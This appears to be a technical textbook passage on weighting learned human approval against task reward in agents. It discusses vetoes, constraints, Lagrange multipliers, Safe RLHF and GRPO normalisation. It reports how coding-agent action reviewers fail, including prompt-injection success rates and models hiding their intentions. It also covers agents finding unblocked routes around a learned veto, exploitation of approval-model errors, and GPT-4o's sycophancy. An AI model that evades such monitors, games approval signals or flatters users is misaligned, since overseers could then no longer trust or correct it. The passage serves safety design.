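The 2023 work on the MACHIAVELLI games used a similar penalty, called an artificial conscience. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that the agents trained without restraint were the best at achieving their goals but behaved unethically most often, and that GPT-4 showed a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically. The artificial conscience made this trade-off less severe. In the later comparison by Mujtaba and colleagues, it reduced violations by about a third and lowered the agent's score from 30 points to 28.

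Both experiments are dated, because their judges and players were far weaker than current models. Researchers later tried other ways of using the same kind of classifier, including the averaging described in the previous section. Developers of coding agents have used much stronger judges to screen real commands, and these judges block actions instead of lowering their scores.

### Forbidding actions outright

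A ban removes unacceptable actions before the agent compares values:

choice = the action with the highest Q(s,a) among those with Ĥ(s,a) ≥ τ

The disk-space agent still chooses B at τ = 0.3 and C at τ = 0.5, but now no value of the shared folder can change those choices. If every action fails the threshold, the agent has nothing to choose from, so the designer has to supply a fallback. The agent could stop, ask a person, or take the action with the highest approval, which would be B if only A and B were available.

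An agent also has to take the ban into account when it plans. In the earlier login example, an agent that learned its action values without the ban still values the administrator login at 10. It logs in as administrator, finds that it may not delete the folder, and does nothing. The remedy is to count only permitted actions when updating Q:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + step size × [r + γ × (highest Q(s′,a′) among permitted a′) − Q(s,a)]

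The administrator login is then worth 0 and the ordinary one 6, so the agent logs in as an ordinary user and asks.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a ban of this kind on human interventions. A person watched an agent learn a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would cause a catastrophe. Each block sent the game a safe action instead and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network trained to predict the blocks then replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Saunders and colleagues began with a very strict threshold for blocking and relaxed it until the agent could learn the game.

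The researchers defined a catastrophe for each of three games. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not die on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the learned veto, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong veto also worked on agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

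A large penalty without a veto was less reliable. Agents that lost points for catastrophes but could still cause them never stopped causing them entirely. In Pong, the reason was forgetting. As an agent continued to learn, its probability of taking a catastrophic action drifted between about one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped attempting catastrophes only when Saunders and colleagues stopped training it and made it always take its top-ranked action. An agent that seems to have learned a restriction may therefore still need the veto.

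In Road Runner the veto failed at first. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. The network blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait for the Coyote in the top right corner of the screen. That position looked unlike the training examples, and the network did not block it. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

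The catastrophes were also easy to prevent, because the agent could avoid each one at the last moment. The person watching needed no skill at the game. Vetoing single actions is much less useful if the decisive mistake comes hundreds of steps before the harm.

Human time was the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

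For Pong this is 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Training a veto takes longer when the agent is already safer, because a person has to watch it for longer to see enough attempted catastrophes. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

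In one version of the method, the agent chooses again when the network blocks an action, and the network never blocks the action it rates least likely to be catastrophic. The agent can therefore always act, but if every option is catastrophic, it takes one of them.

### A limit on expected disapproval

The designer can also set a limit, d, on how much disapproval the agent's policy should expect to cause:

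maximise Σ_a π(a) Q(s,a), subject to Σ_a π(a) × (1 − Ĥ(s,a)) ≤ d

For a single choice, d = 0.6 requires an average approval of at least 0.40. B meets that limit exactly, but so does the random mixture of A and C that beat it under the weighted sum, and the mixture again has the higher average value. The two rules behave alike because Lagrange multipliers, covered in the next section, turn a limit on an average into a weighted sum. With a limit, though, the designer states how much disapproval is tolerable, and the weight follows from that.

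Under a limit on average disapproval, harmless actions can offset bad ones over a long task. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.1 over 100 actions, a total of 10. Ten deletions of shared folders add 9.5, so the agent stays within the limit if the other 90 actions add no more than 0.5 in total. To prevent this, a designer can apply the limit to every action separately, which makes it a ban with τ = 1 − d. The designer could also limit the penalty in the worst few per cent of cases instead of the average, an option that Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) mention in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

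If every action breaks the limit, the problem has no solution. In the disk-space example, the lowest disapproval is C's 0.05, so no policy satisfies a limit of 0.04. Skalse and colleagues see this as a practical weakness of constraints, because a designer has to know in advance what level of safety is achievable.

### Ranking approval above the task

A lexicographic rule ranks objectives the way a dictionary orders words. The first letter decides, and the second matters only when the first letters are the same. With approval first and a slack of δ, the agent works in two steps:

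1. keep every action whose Ĥ(s,a) is within δ of the highest available
2. choose the one with the highest Q(s,a)

The highest approval in the disk-space example is 0.95. The agent asks first if the slack is below 0.55, deletes old files if it is at least 0.55 but below 0.90, and deletes the shared folder if it is 0.90 or more.

This rule always produces a choice, because the most approved action is always within the slack. If only A and B are available, any slack below 0.35 leads to B, whereas the fixed penalty led to A. But the standard is relative, so if all four actions had an approval of 0.001, they would all pass the first step and the agent would delete the shared folder. A designer who wants the agent to stop in such cases also needs an absolute threshold.

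Without slack, the agent gives up any amount of task value for the smallest gain in approval. If the approval model scored doing nothing at 0.96 and a useful action at 0.95, the agent would do nothing, even though a difference of 0.01 could easily be an error. The rule therefore needs some slack when the approval model is learned.

A strict ranking can also express preferences that no weighted sum can. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, normally assumes continuity, which means that if someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a bad one, then some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive to them as the middling outcome. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an unsafe outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe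 option. This preference violates continuity, and no single reward can represent it, so the agent has to compare two numbers in order, starting with the one for safety.

For a fixed list of actions, a large enough weight can reproduce the ranking. In the running example, any λ above about 26.7 puts all four actions in order of approval. But if the chance of harm can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight reproduces the ranking in every case, because the reward will outweigh a small enough chance of harm. Shakerinava and colleagues also show that the best policies under a ranking, unlike those under a constraint, keep many convenient properties of the best policies for a single reward.

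Skalse and colleagues developed ways of learning such policies. One method keeps a separate action value for each objective, so the agent can rank actions by the approval it expects over the whole task. When it updates the values for lower-ranked objectives, it considers only next actions that pass the comparison on higher-ranked ones, much like the remedy for the administrator login. They prove that the agent ends up with the right policy if the slack is smaller than the smallest gap between any two action values, which a designer can rarely know beforehand. For larger slacks, they prove only that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most δ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.01 at each step can therefore lead to a loss of up to 1 over the task. The method does not keep the agent safe while it is still learning.

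Larger tolerances are harder to justify in theory. Ordinary Q-learning depends on an equation that defines each action's value in terms of the best action that can follow it. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this equation does not hold for ranked objectives with thresholds, so the obvious extension of Q-learning loses its guarantees.

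### Ranking the task first

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) reverse the order. They put the task first, then use approval to reduce side effects within a slack, which is a limit on how much task performance may be lost. In their example, a robot pushing a box across a room dirties a rug because its designer didn't consider rugs. If going around the rug takes ten times as long, the owner may prefer to accept some dirt.

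The agent picks situations and actions at random and asks whether each action is acceptable. It records a penalty of 0 for approval and a fixed positive number for disapproval. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses these answers to predict penalties in new cases. The agent then plans again, looking for the policy with the lowest total penalty among those whose expected task reward is within δ of the best. To enforce this limit at each step, it keeps only actions whose task value is within (1−γ)δ of the highest.

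Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. The agent solves the task with every action available, then without the disapproved ones, and the slack is the difference in expected reward. If a strict judge in the disk-space example disapproves of both A and B, the best value falls from 10 to 6, so the slack is 4 and the agent asks first. If a lenient judge objects only to A, the slack is 2 and the agent deletes old files. If the agent cannot finish the task without side effects, the calculated slack is infinite and the user has to choose a number.

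The tests used box-pushing and driving tasks in small grid worlds, with an oracle supplying the answers. Strict approval reduced side effects substantially after 500 queries. Lenient approval did less well because it contained no information about mild harm. Strict approval also did worse when side effects were unavoidable, because the agent could not tell mild harm from severe. Learning also failed when the agent's description of a situation left out relevant features, such as the type of floor, which an agent must record to learn to avoid rugs.

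The method is meant for side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, because disapproval does not always prevent an action. In the running example, the agent deletes the shared folder whenever the slack is below 2, however strongly people disapprove.

A follow-up, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), replaced the ranking with a weighted sum of task reward and learned penalty. The agent chooses what kind of feedback to request based on how much it expects to learn and how much effort each kind takes. With simulated users, learning from approval alone took more queries than learning from corrections, in which a person stops the agent and shows it a better action. Approval worked considerably better when combined with corrections. In a city navigation task, avoiding damage raised the average cost of reaching the goal from 36 to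 49.

### Classifiers that approve a coding agent's actions

By 2026, developers were using learned vetoes in ordinary products. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review both use a language model, instead of the user, to approve a coding agent's commands. Each blocks any command the model rejects, however much that command would advance the task.

Neither system reviews every action. Anthropic lets its agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, because users can inspect and undo the edits. OpenAI's agent works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach, and a separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox,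 and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The two companies have published these error rates:

| Developer and test | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real actions | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | – |
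| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic: 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | – |
| OpenAI: real requests that users approved | – | 0.9% |
| OpenAI: synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% | – |
| OpenAI: synthetic hostile instructions | 0.7% | – |

The rows can't be used to rank the two products, because the companies used different tests. Some of the OpenAI refusals counted as wrong may have been right, since the test treats the user's approval as correct. The figure for hostile instructions covers three serious kinds of attack. Across all kinds, the reviewer approved 9.8%, mostly cases it rated as not serious enough to refuse.

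Anthropic's classifier refused 89% of the 1,053 commands from the experiment with paid testers, who had refused 13.6%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that it let through. Unlike the testers', its performance did not decline in long sessions. Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users choose the mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

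A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs suggests that a veto helps more when the model itself is more vulnerable to attack. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.8% of the time with the Auto-review veto, which OpenAI has since updated. Attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded 0.09% of the time without the auto mode veto and never with it.

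In both companies' systems, an agent whose action is refused receives an explanation and tries something safer, so a wrong refusal does little harm. Retrying also gives the agent more chances to find an action that the classifier wrongly accepts, so both systems stop after repeated refusals. Anthropic's system stops after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and a person takes over. If nobody is available, the program shuts down.

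The user's instructions can make a risky action acceptable, so the same command may pass in one session and fail in another. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which are actions that auto mode blocks even when the user asks for them, including sending code or passwords to outside destinations. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. They add that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

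## Choosing how much weight approval gets

In the plain sum Q + λĤ, the approval weight λ is an exchange rate between task value and approval. With λ = 5, the disk-space agent gives up as much as five units of task value for one point of approval. The right λ depends on the units of both signals. If the designer scores approval from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, λ = 0.05 produces the same behaviour. If the designer multiplies both the rewards and λ by ten, every choice stays the same. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) point out in *IncentRL* that a weight of 1 therefore does not, in general, balance the two signals evenly.

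Retraining the approval model can change the effective weight of approval even if λ stays the same. Suppose a calibration correction makes the scores less extreme, so that the score for deleting the shared folder rises from 0.05 to 0.2 and the score for asking first falls from 0.95 to 0.8. The break-even weight between the two actions rises from 4.4 to 6.7, so an agent with λ = 5 switches from asking first to deleting the folder.

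Designers can avoid some of this by dividing each signal by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) includes a version of its method that does not depend on the relative scales of reward and penalty. However, the result of standardising depends on which cases are used to calculate the standard deviation. Over the four disk-space actions, the break-even weight becomes 0.40 in standardised units. Adding a fifth option, wiping the whole disk, with a value of −40 and an approval of 0.01, increases the standard deviation of Q fivefold and lowers the break-even weight to 0.09. At a standardised weight of 0.3, the agent therefore deletes the folder when it has the original four options but asks first when wiping the disk is added, even though it would never choose to wipe the disk.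 It is safer to calculate the standard deviations once, over a large fixed set of situations.

### Trying a range of weights

The most direct way to choose λ is to run the agent at many weights and plot the task value it achieves against how much people approve of its behaviour. For the disk-space job alone, the plot has two points, one for deleting the shared folder and one for asking first. Over many jobs with different break-even weights, the curve becomes smoother, and a designer can look for a region where a small loss of value brings a large gain in approval. The approval figures should come from new human judgements because changing λ cannot correct errors in Ĥ, and an agent that optimises the sum well never scores worse on Ĥ as λ rises, whether or not Ĥ is right.

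Knox and Stone ran a sweep of this kind in 2012 because their earlier comparisons had used each method's best weight without addressing how to find it. They tested how badly each method did at its worst weight, how wide a range of weights helped, and whether any weight worked on both the car and cart pole tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. For action biasing, the useful weights extended to roughly 100 on the car task and 200 on cart pole, although a step in either task is worth only one point and Ĥ mostly ranged from −2 to 2. These starting weights faded during training, so the sweep gives little guidance on choosing a weight that stays constant.

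Wu, Kang and Yin analyse both ends of such a sweep. Their agent learns from r − λ × penalty, where the penalty measures how far an action's outcomes are from preferred ones. They wrote the preferences by hand instead of learning them from people, but their mathematics covers any fixed penalty between 0 and a maximum C, including 1 − Ĥ. At small weights, the agent gives up at most λC/(1−γ) of task value. Let Δ be the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other action in the same situation. The best policy does not change at all if

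λC / (1 − γ) < Δ

A weight below this bound cannot change the agent's choice, so the penalty does no harm if approval is meant only to speed up learning, but it also cannot restrain the agent. In the disk-space example, γ = 0, C = 0.95 and Δ = 2, which gives a bound of about 2.1. The true threshold is 4.4, so the bound is loose.

When the weight λ is large, the agent's total expected penalty is within 2R/(λ(1−γ)) of the lowest achievable, where R is the largest reward. This guarantee is also weak, because in the disk-space example it only guarantees a penalty within 0.1 of the minimum once λ reaches 200.

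Between the two ends, a small change in weight can change behaviour abruptly. In one example, an action earns 1 with a penalty of ln 4, and the alternative earns nothing with no penalty. The agent takes the rewarded action at any weight below 0.721 and gives up the entire reward at any weight above it.

Wu, Kang and Yin also report an experiment in which an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After two million training steps it succeeded 98% of the time with a weight of 0.01 and 90.5% of the time with no penalty, averaged over three runs. The penalty grew with distance from the goal but was never zero, so it may have helped simply by penalising every extra step. They have designed a comparison to separate these effects but have not yet run it.

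They also describe an automatic search that trains agents at sampled weights, then samples more often near the weights with the highest success rates. The average sampled weight fell from 0.106 in the first round to 0.017 in the fourth. A small weight is fine if the task reward is right, but if a designer tuned a safety restraint this way, the search would tend to select weights too small to restrain the agent.

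Another automatic method has a similar flaw. Knox and Stone describe work by Sridharan that gives approval more weight the more the policies based on Q and Ĥ agree. This can help a learner, but it gives approval the least influence where the policies conflict, which is where a restraint is needed.

### Varying the weight by time and place

A weight that only fades suits a trainer who finishes before the agent starts learning from rewards. Knox and Stone also wanted trainers to be able to step in at any point, so they made the weight, λ, depend on how recently somebody had trained the agent in similar situations. They call this mechanism an eligibility module.

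The module covers the possible situations and actions with overlapping zones. For each zone i, a feature fᵢ between 0 and 1 measures how close the current situation and action are to the zone's centre, and a trace eᵢ, also between 0 and 1, records recent training there. At every step the module updates the traces:

during training: eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2fᵢ)

otherwise: eᵢ ← eᵢ × decay factor

The weight is an average of the traces that counts nearby zones most:

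λ(s,a) = λ_max × Σᵢ eᵢfᵢ / Σᵢ fᵢ

If there are two zones and the trainer has just worked on one of them, the traces are 1 and 0. An action with features 0.8 and 0.2 then gets 80% of the maximum weight, and one with features 0.2 and 0.8 gets 20%. Five training steps at the centre of a zone fill its trace. With a decay factor of, say, 0.99, a hundred steps without training would cut the trace to 37%.

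One of the two researchers did all the training, in sessions of about 8 minutes for the car and 15 for cart pole. Training began either at once or after the agent had made 20 or 25 attempts by itself. Each task had twelve runs, three for each combination of method and starting time, which was too few for statistical significance. Every condition beat plain Sarsa, and even the closest earned almost twice as much reward. Training from the start gave the highest average reward over a run. When Knox and Stone compared equal numbers of attempts from the start of training, the agents that had first learned alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth. A trainer who arrives late therefore doesn't need to make the agent start again.

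Like any fading weight, the module has a weakness as a restraint, because the agent can return to disapproved actions in situations where nobody has trained it recently. With action biasing, the weight can also differ between actions in the same situation, so the agent discounts most of the predicted disapproval for an action unlike any in recent training. A safety designer could keep the weight local but base it on something else, such as how much damage is possible in a situation.

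### Setting a limit and letting training find the weight

A designer who has set a limit d on expected disapproval can use a Lagrange multiplier to find the matching weight. The agent maximises

expected Q(s,a) − λ × (expected disapproval − d)

and after each round of training the program adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (measured disapproval − d))

The weight λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. Bista describes λ in this role as "a learned price of constraint violation".

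If disapproval is 1 − Ĥ in the disk-space example, with d = 0.3, a step size of 2 and a starting weight of λ = 0, the agent begins by deleting the shared folder. Deleting has a disapproval of 0.95, so λ rises by 2 × (0.95 − 0.3) = 1.3 each time. After four deletions λ is 5.2, above the break-even value of 4.4, and the agent asks first. Asking has a disapproval of 0.05, so λ falls by 0.5 a round. Two rounds later it is 4.2, and the agent deletes the folder again. λ keeps crossing the break-even value in this way, and in the long run the agent deletes the folder about 28% of the time, which makes the average disapproval equal to d.

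Stooke and colleagues report that ordinary multiplier updates oscillate and overshoot, so agents break the limit during training. They treat the multiplier as a controller, like the one in a heating system. The ordinary update responds only to the total of past violations. They add a term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast it is changing, which reduces the oscillation.

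Some researchers let the multiplier vary by situation, much as Knox and Stone did with their weight. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to produce a λ for each state. The network makes the oscillation worse, and the paper's main contribution is a way to stabilise it.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) extended the multiplier to language models. Annotators ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a separate model, with the labels fixing the zero point so that harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones below.

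Annotators also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be harmless but settled for a limit on the average harm score, which reinforcement learning handles more easily but which lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. The multiplier changes by

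λ ← λ × exp(step size × λ × (average harm score − limit))

The exponential keeps λ positive. But because λ appears inside the exponential, the same violation raises λ by a smaller percentage when λ is low, so the weight recovers slowly after a large drop.

"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes three rounds of data collection and training that started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. A multiplier adjusted the weight on harmlessness relative to helpfulness during training. The share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. Much of that improvement could come from the new data, which included prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence about the multiplier's effect. As judged by GPT-4,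 weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the multiplier. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should have the same best policy, so the multiplier's advantage must come from adjusting the weight during training or from values that the comparison skipped.

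Later work still builds on *Safe RLHF*, although it is now old and its models handled only single exchanges. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which requires the safety limit to hold with high confidence. The 2026 paper itself proposes making the trade-off while the model generates text, without retraining it.

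*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tests a different way of learning the harm score from preferences. The model trained this way beat the starting model on harmlessness in 82.1% of comparisons, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF and 60.7% for a model trained for helpfulness alone. Helpful answers therefore also tend to be harmless in this kind of data, so the choice of λ probably matters less than it would for an agent whose most valuable actions are the ones people object to.

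### How training can cancel a weight

A designer can choose a sensible λ and still find that it has little effect, because many training algorithms rescale rewards. One example is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a common form of the training described earlier that compares a language model's attempts at the same task. In a group of G attempts, each one gets the signal

signal = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

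Training makes attempts with positive signals more likely and those with negative signals less likely.

Suppose that a task sometimes contains a hidden hazard and that G = 8. Six attempts act directly, succeed and earn 1. One checks for the hazard first and earns 0.6, because checking takes effort. One acts directly and does damage, which earns −1. The signals change as follows when the designer multiplies the penalty:

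| Attempt | Original penalty | Penalty × 4 | Penalty × 8 | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acts directly, no damage | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Checks first | −0.15 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Acts directly, does damage | −2.59 | −2.64 | −2.64 | −2.65 |

Making the penalty eight times larger barely changes the signal for the harmful attempt. Once the penalty P is much larger than the other rewards, the group mean is close to −P/8 and the standard deviation is close to P√7/8, so P cancels when the reward is normalised. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *TAP* that, as the penalty grows, a single violator's signal in a group of G attempts tends to −√(G−1), which is −2.65 for G = 8. With k equal violations, each violator's signal tends to −√((G−k)/k).

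The larger penalty helps the careful attempt in this group, but it has no effect on groups where nothing goes wrong. If seven attempts act directly and earn 1 while one checks and earns 0.6, the careful attempt gets a signal of −2.65, as strong as the signal against a catastrophe with an unlimited penalty. If each attempt has a 10% chance of meeting the hazard, 43% of groups contain no hazard, and the careful attempt's typical gains of 0.4 to 0.6 in the other groups are too small to offset its losses in these.

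Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a related problem when they added Lagrange multipliers to GRPO. If a program adds the weighted reward and penalties together before standardising the total, changing one weight also changes the influence of all the others. They standardise each signal separately and apply the weights afterwards:

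signal = λ_R × standardised reward − λ × standardised penalty

where λ_R is the weight on reward and the weights sum to one. A lone violator's standardised penalty is still √(G−1), but λ now multiplies it and no longer cancels. *GDPO* (2026) also standardises rewards separately, because summing them first can give different combinations of rewards the same signal.

Girgis and colleagues tested the method on a driving benchmark whose score drops to zero for a scene if the car crashes, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or runs a red light. They asked for 99% compliance with each of the first three rules. On real scenes, the model scored 0.65 before reinforcement learning. Training with fixed weights lowered the score to between 0.45 and 0.62, even when the researchers had chosen the weights from the model's earlier behaviour. Training with multipliers raised it to 0.74 when the program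 standardised the total and 0.77 when it standardised each signal. This is good evidence for setting a limit instead of guessing a weight. But the car stayed within the drivable area in only 93% of real scenes, so setting a limit did not guarantee compliance. The rules were also simple programs, and the test involved no learned model of approval.

### Larger penalties against a risk-averse objective

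Dong and colleagues tested larger penalties on SafeTask, their set of 1,295 simulated jobs for agents that use software tools. The user's request is always harmless, but a hidden hazard is present in about 12% of episodes, and acting without checking then usually causes damage that nobody can undo. They trained three small open models and measured how often each caused harm when the hazard was present:

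| Method | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Prompt asking for caution | 85.5% | 80.0% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| GRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

GRPO made every model less safe, and neither the larger penalties nor the multiplier brought harm down to its level before training. Tail-aware post-training (TAP) reduced harm in all three models, and agents trained with it still completed 94% to 99% of the jobs when no hazard was present.

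TAP changes how the training objective treats rare losses. Suppose that acting without checking has a 10% chance of losing 1.5 in reward, and that checking lowers reward by 0.3. The expected loss from not checking is only 0.15, so an agent that maximises average reward doesn't check. A risk-averse user might still prefer the certain loss of 0.3, as people do when they buy insurance. With the degree of risk aversion that Dong and colleagues chose, the user would accept a certain loss of up to 0.53.

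To train for this preference, TAP standardises the rewards in a group to get zᵢ for each attempt and then calculates

wᵢ = exp(−2zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−2zⱼ)

signal = 1 − G × wᵢ

The exponential gives the worst attempts most of the weight. In the group of eight above, with the original penalty, it changes the signal for the harmful attempt from −2.59 to −6.84 and the signal for checking from −0.15 to 0.94, so training now encourages checking.

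The same formula gives a lone careful attempt a more negative signal, −6.87, when nothing in the group goes wrong. TAP therefore probably depends on groups large enough to include some harm. Dong and colleagues used groups of 32. On a task with an 8% hazard rate, about 93% of such groups would encounter the hazard at least once.

TAP's advantage is less general than it appears in the table. For OLMo, asking for caution worked slightly better. Dong and colleagues kept only tasks in which acting directly earns more on average than the best safe approach, so an agent that maximises average reward ought to take the risk. Nearly all the results come from single training runs. The multiplier may not have had time to work, since training on SafeTask lasted 40 steps, while the multipliers in the driving experiment took hundreds or thousands to take effect.

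Dong and colleagues conclude that designers need to change the objective, not the size of the penalty. But they accept that a larger penalty could favour checking if GRPO did not standardise the rewards, so another possible remedy is to remove the standardisation and increase the penalty. In the insurance example, more than doubling the penalty would then be enough. Their comparisons did not include GRPO without standardisation.

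The harm penalty in this study is also computed by a program from the state of the simulated environment rather than learned, so it is always correct. If a designer included λĤ in the reward, GRPO would rescale it in the same way, and TAP would concentrate training on whatever Ĥ scored worst, including cases it scored wrongly.

### A new approval signal that weakened an existing restraint

Adding another signal can also weaken a restraint. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

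OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers.

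Adding users' ratings to a weighted sum can change which reply training favours, even if the weight of the primary signal stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 1.0. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, training favours the flattering reply only when the ratings have a weight above 0.8. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gives no weights.

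OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It finished the rollout on April 25, 2025, changed the model's standing instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version the day after that. Trial users' reactions were a poor check on this update because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A developer who adds a signal needs to retest the behaviour that the old signals were restraining, using a measure that does not depend on the new signal.

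OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and treat such problems as reasons to block a launch. It did not report retraining the model without the ratings signal, so it remains uncertain how much of the change came from user approval.

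## How agents exploit errors in the approval model, and what reduces it

A well-chosen weight helps little if the approval model overrates a harmful action. An agent that compares many actions will often find such errors without looking for them, because the actions with the highest scores include those the model overrates most.

### Errors of the model and errors of people

Predicted approval can differ from the judgement of well-informed people for two reasons:

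Ĥ(s,a) = true approval + people's error + model's error

True approval is how people would judge the action if they had the relevant facts and enough time. People's error is the difference between true approval and the judgements they actually give. The model's error is the difference between those judgements and its predictions.

Suppose the disk-space agent finds a fifth action, E, which compresses the shared folder and locks it in an archive that nobody else can open. This frees almost as much space as deleting the folder, so Q = 9.5. The people who use the folder would hate it, so true approval is 0.10. But the approval model predicts 0.90, perhaps because everyone could open the archives in its training data.

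That is the model's error, and asking the folder's users would expose it. But if people had rated such actions by reading the agent's own report, in which it stated only that it had archived the folder, they might well have approved. A perfect model of their ratings would then also have given E a high score.

### How selection favours errors

Suppose that an action's score is its true approval plus an error, and that across the actions an agent considers, the two are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The standard deviation of scores is then √2 times that of true approval. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 actions has a score about 2.5 × √2, or 3.5, standard deviations of true approval above average. On average, half of this gain is error, and the action's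 true approval is only about 1.8 standard deviations above average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions:

true share of the gain = variance of true approval / (variance of true approval + variance of error)

The rule applies both to people's errors in judgement and to the model's errors in predicting those judgements. If the two are independent and each varies as much as true approval, picking the option the model scores highest out of 100 gains only about 1.4 standard deviations of true approval. With a perfect model of people's judgements, the gain would be about 1.8. If people also made no errors, it would be about 2.5.

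When the model's errors are normally distributed, searching through more actions still helps, though true approval rises less than the scores do. Rare but very large errors can make more search harmful. Suppose a model overrates one action in 1,000 on average, by ten standard deviations, and scores the rest correctly. An agent that picks the best-scoring of 100 actions gets an average true approval of about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If it picks from 1,000 actions, the average falls to about 1.4, because 63% of the time at least one action is overrated and the agent picks an overrated one.

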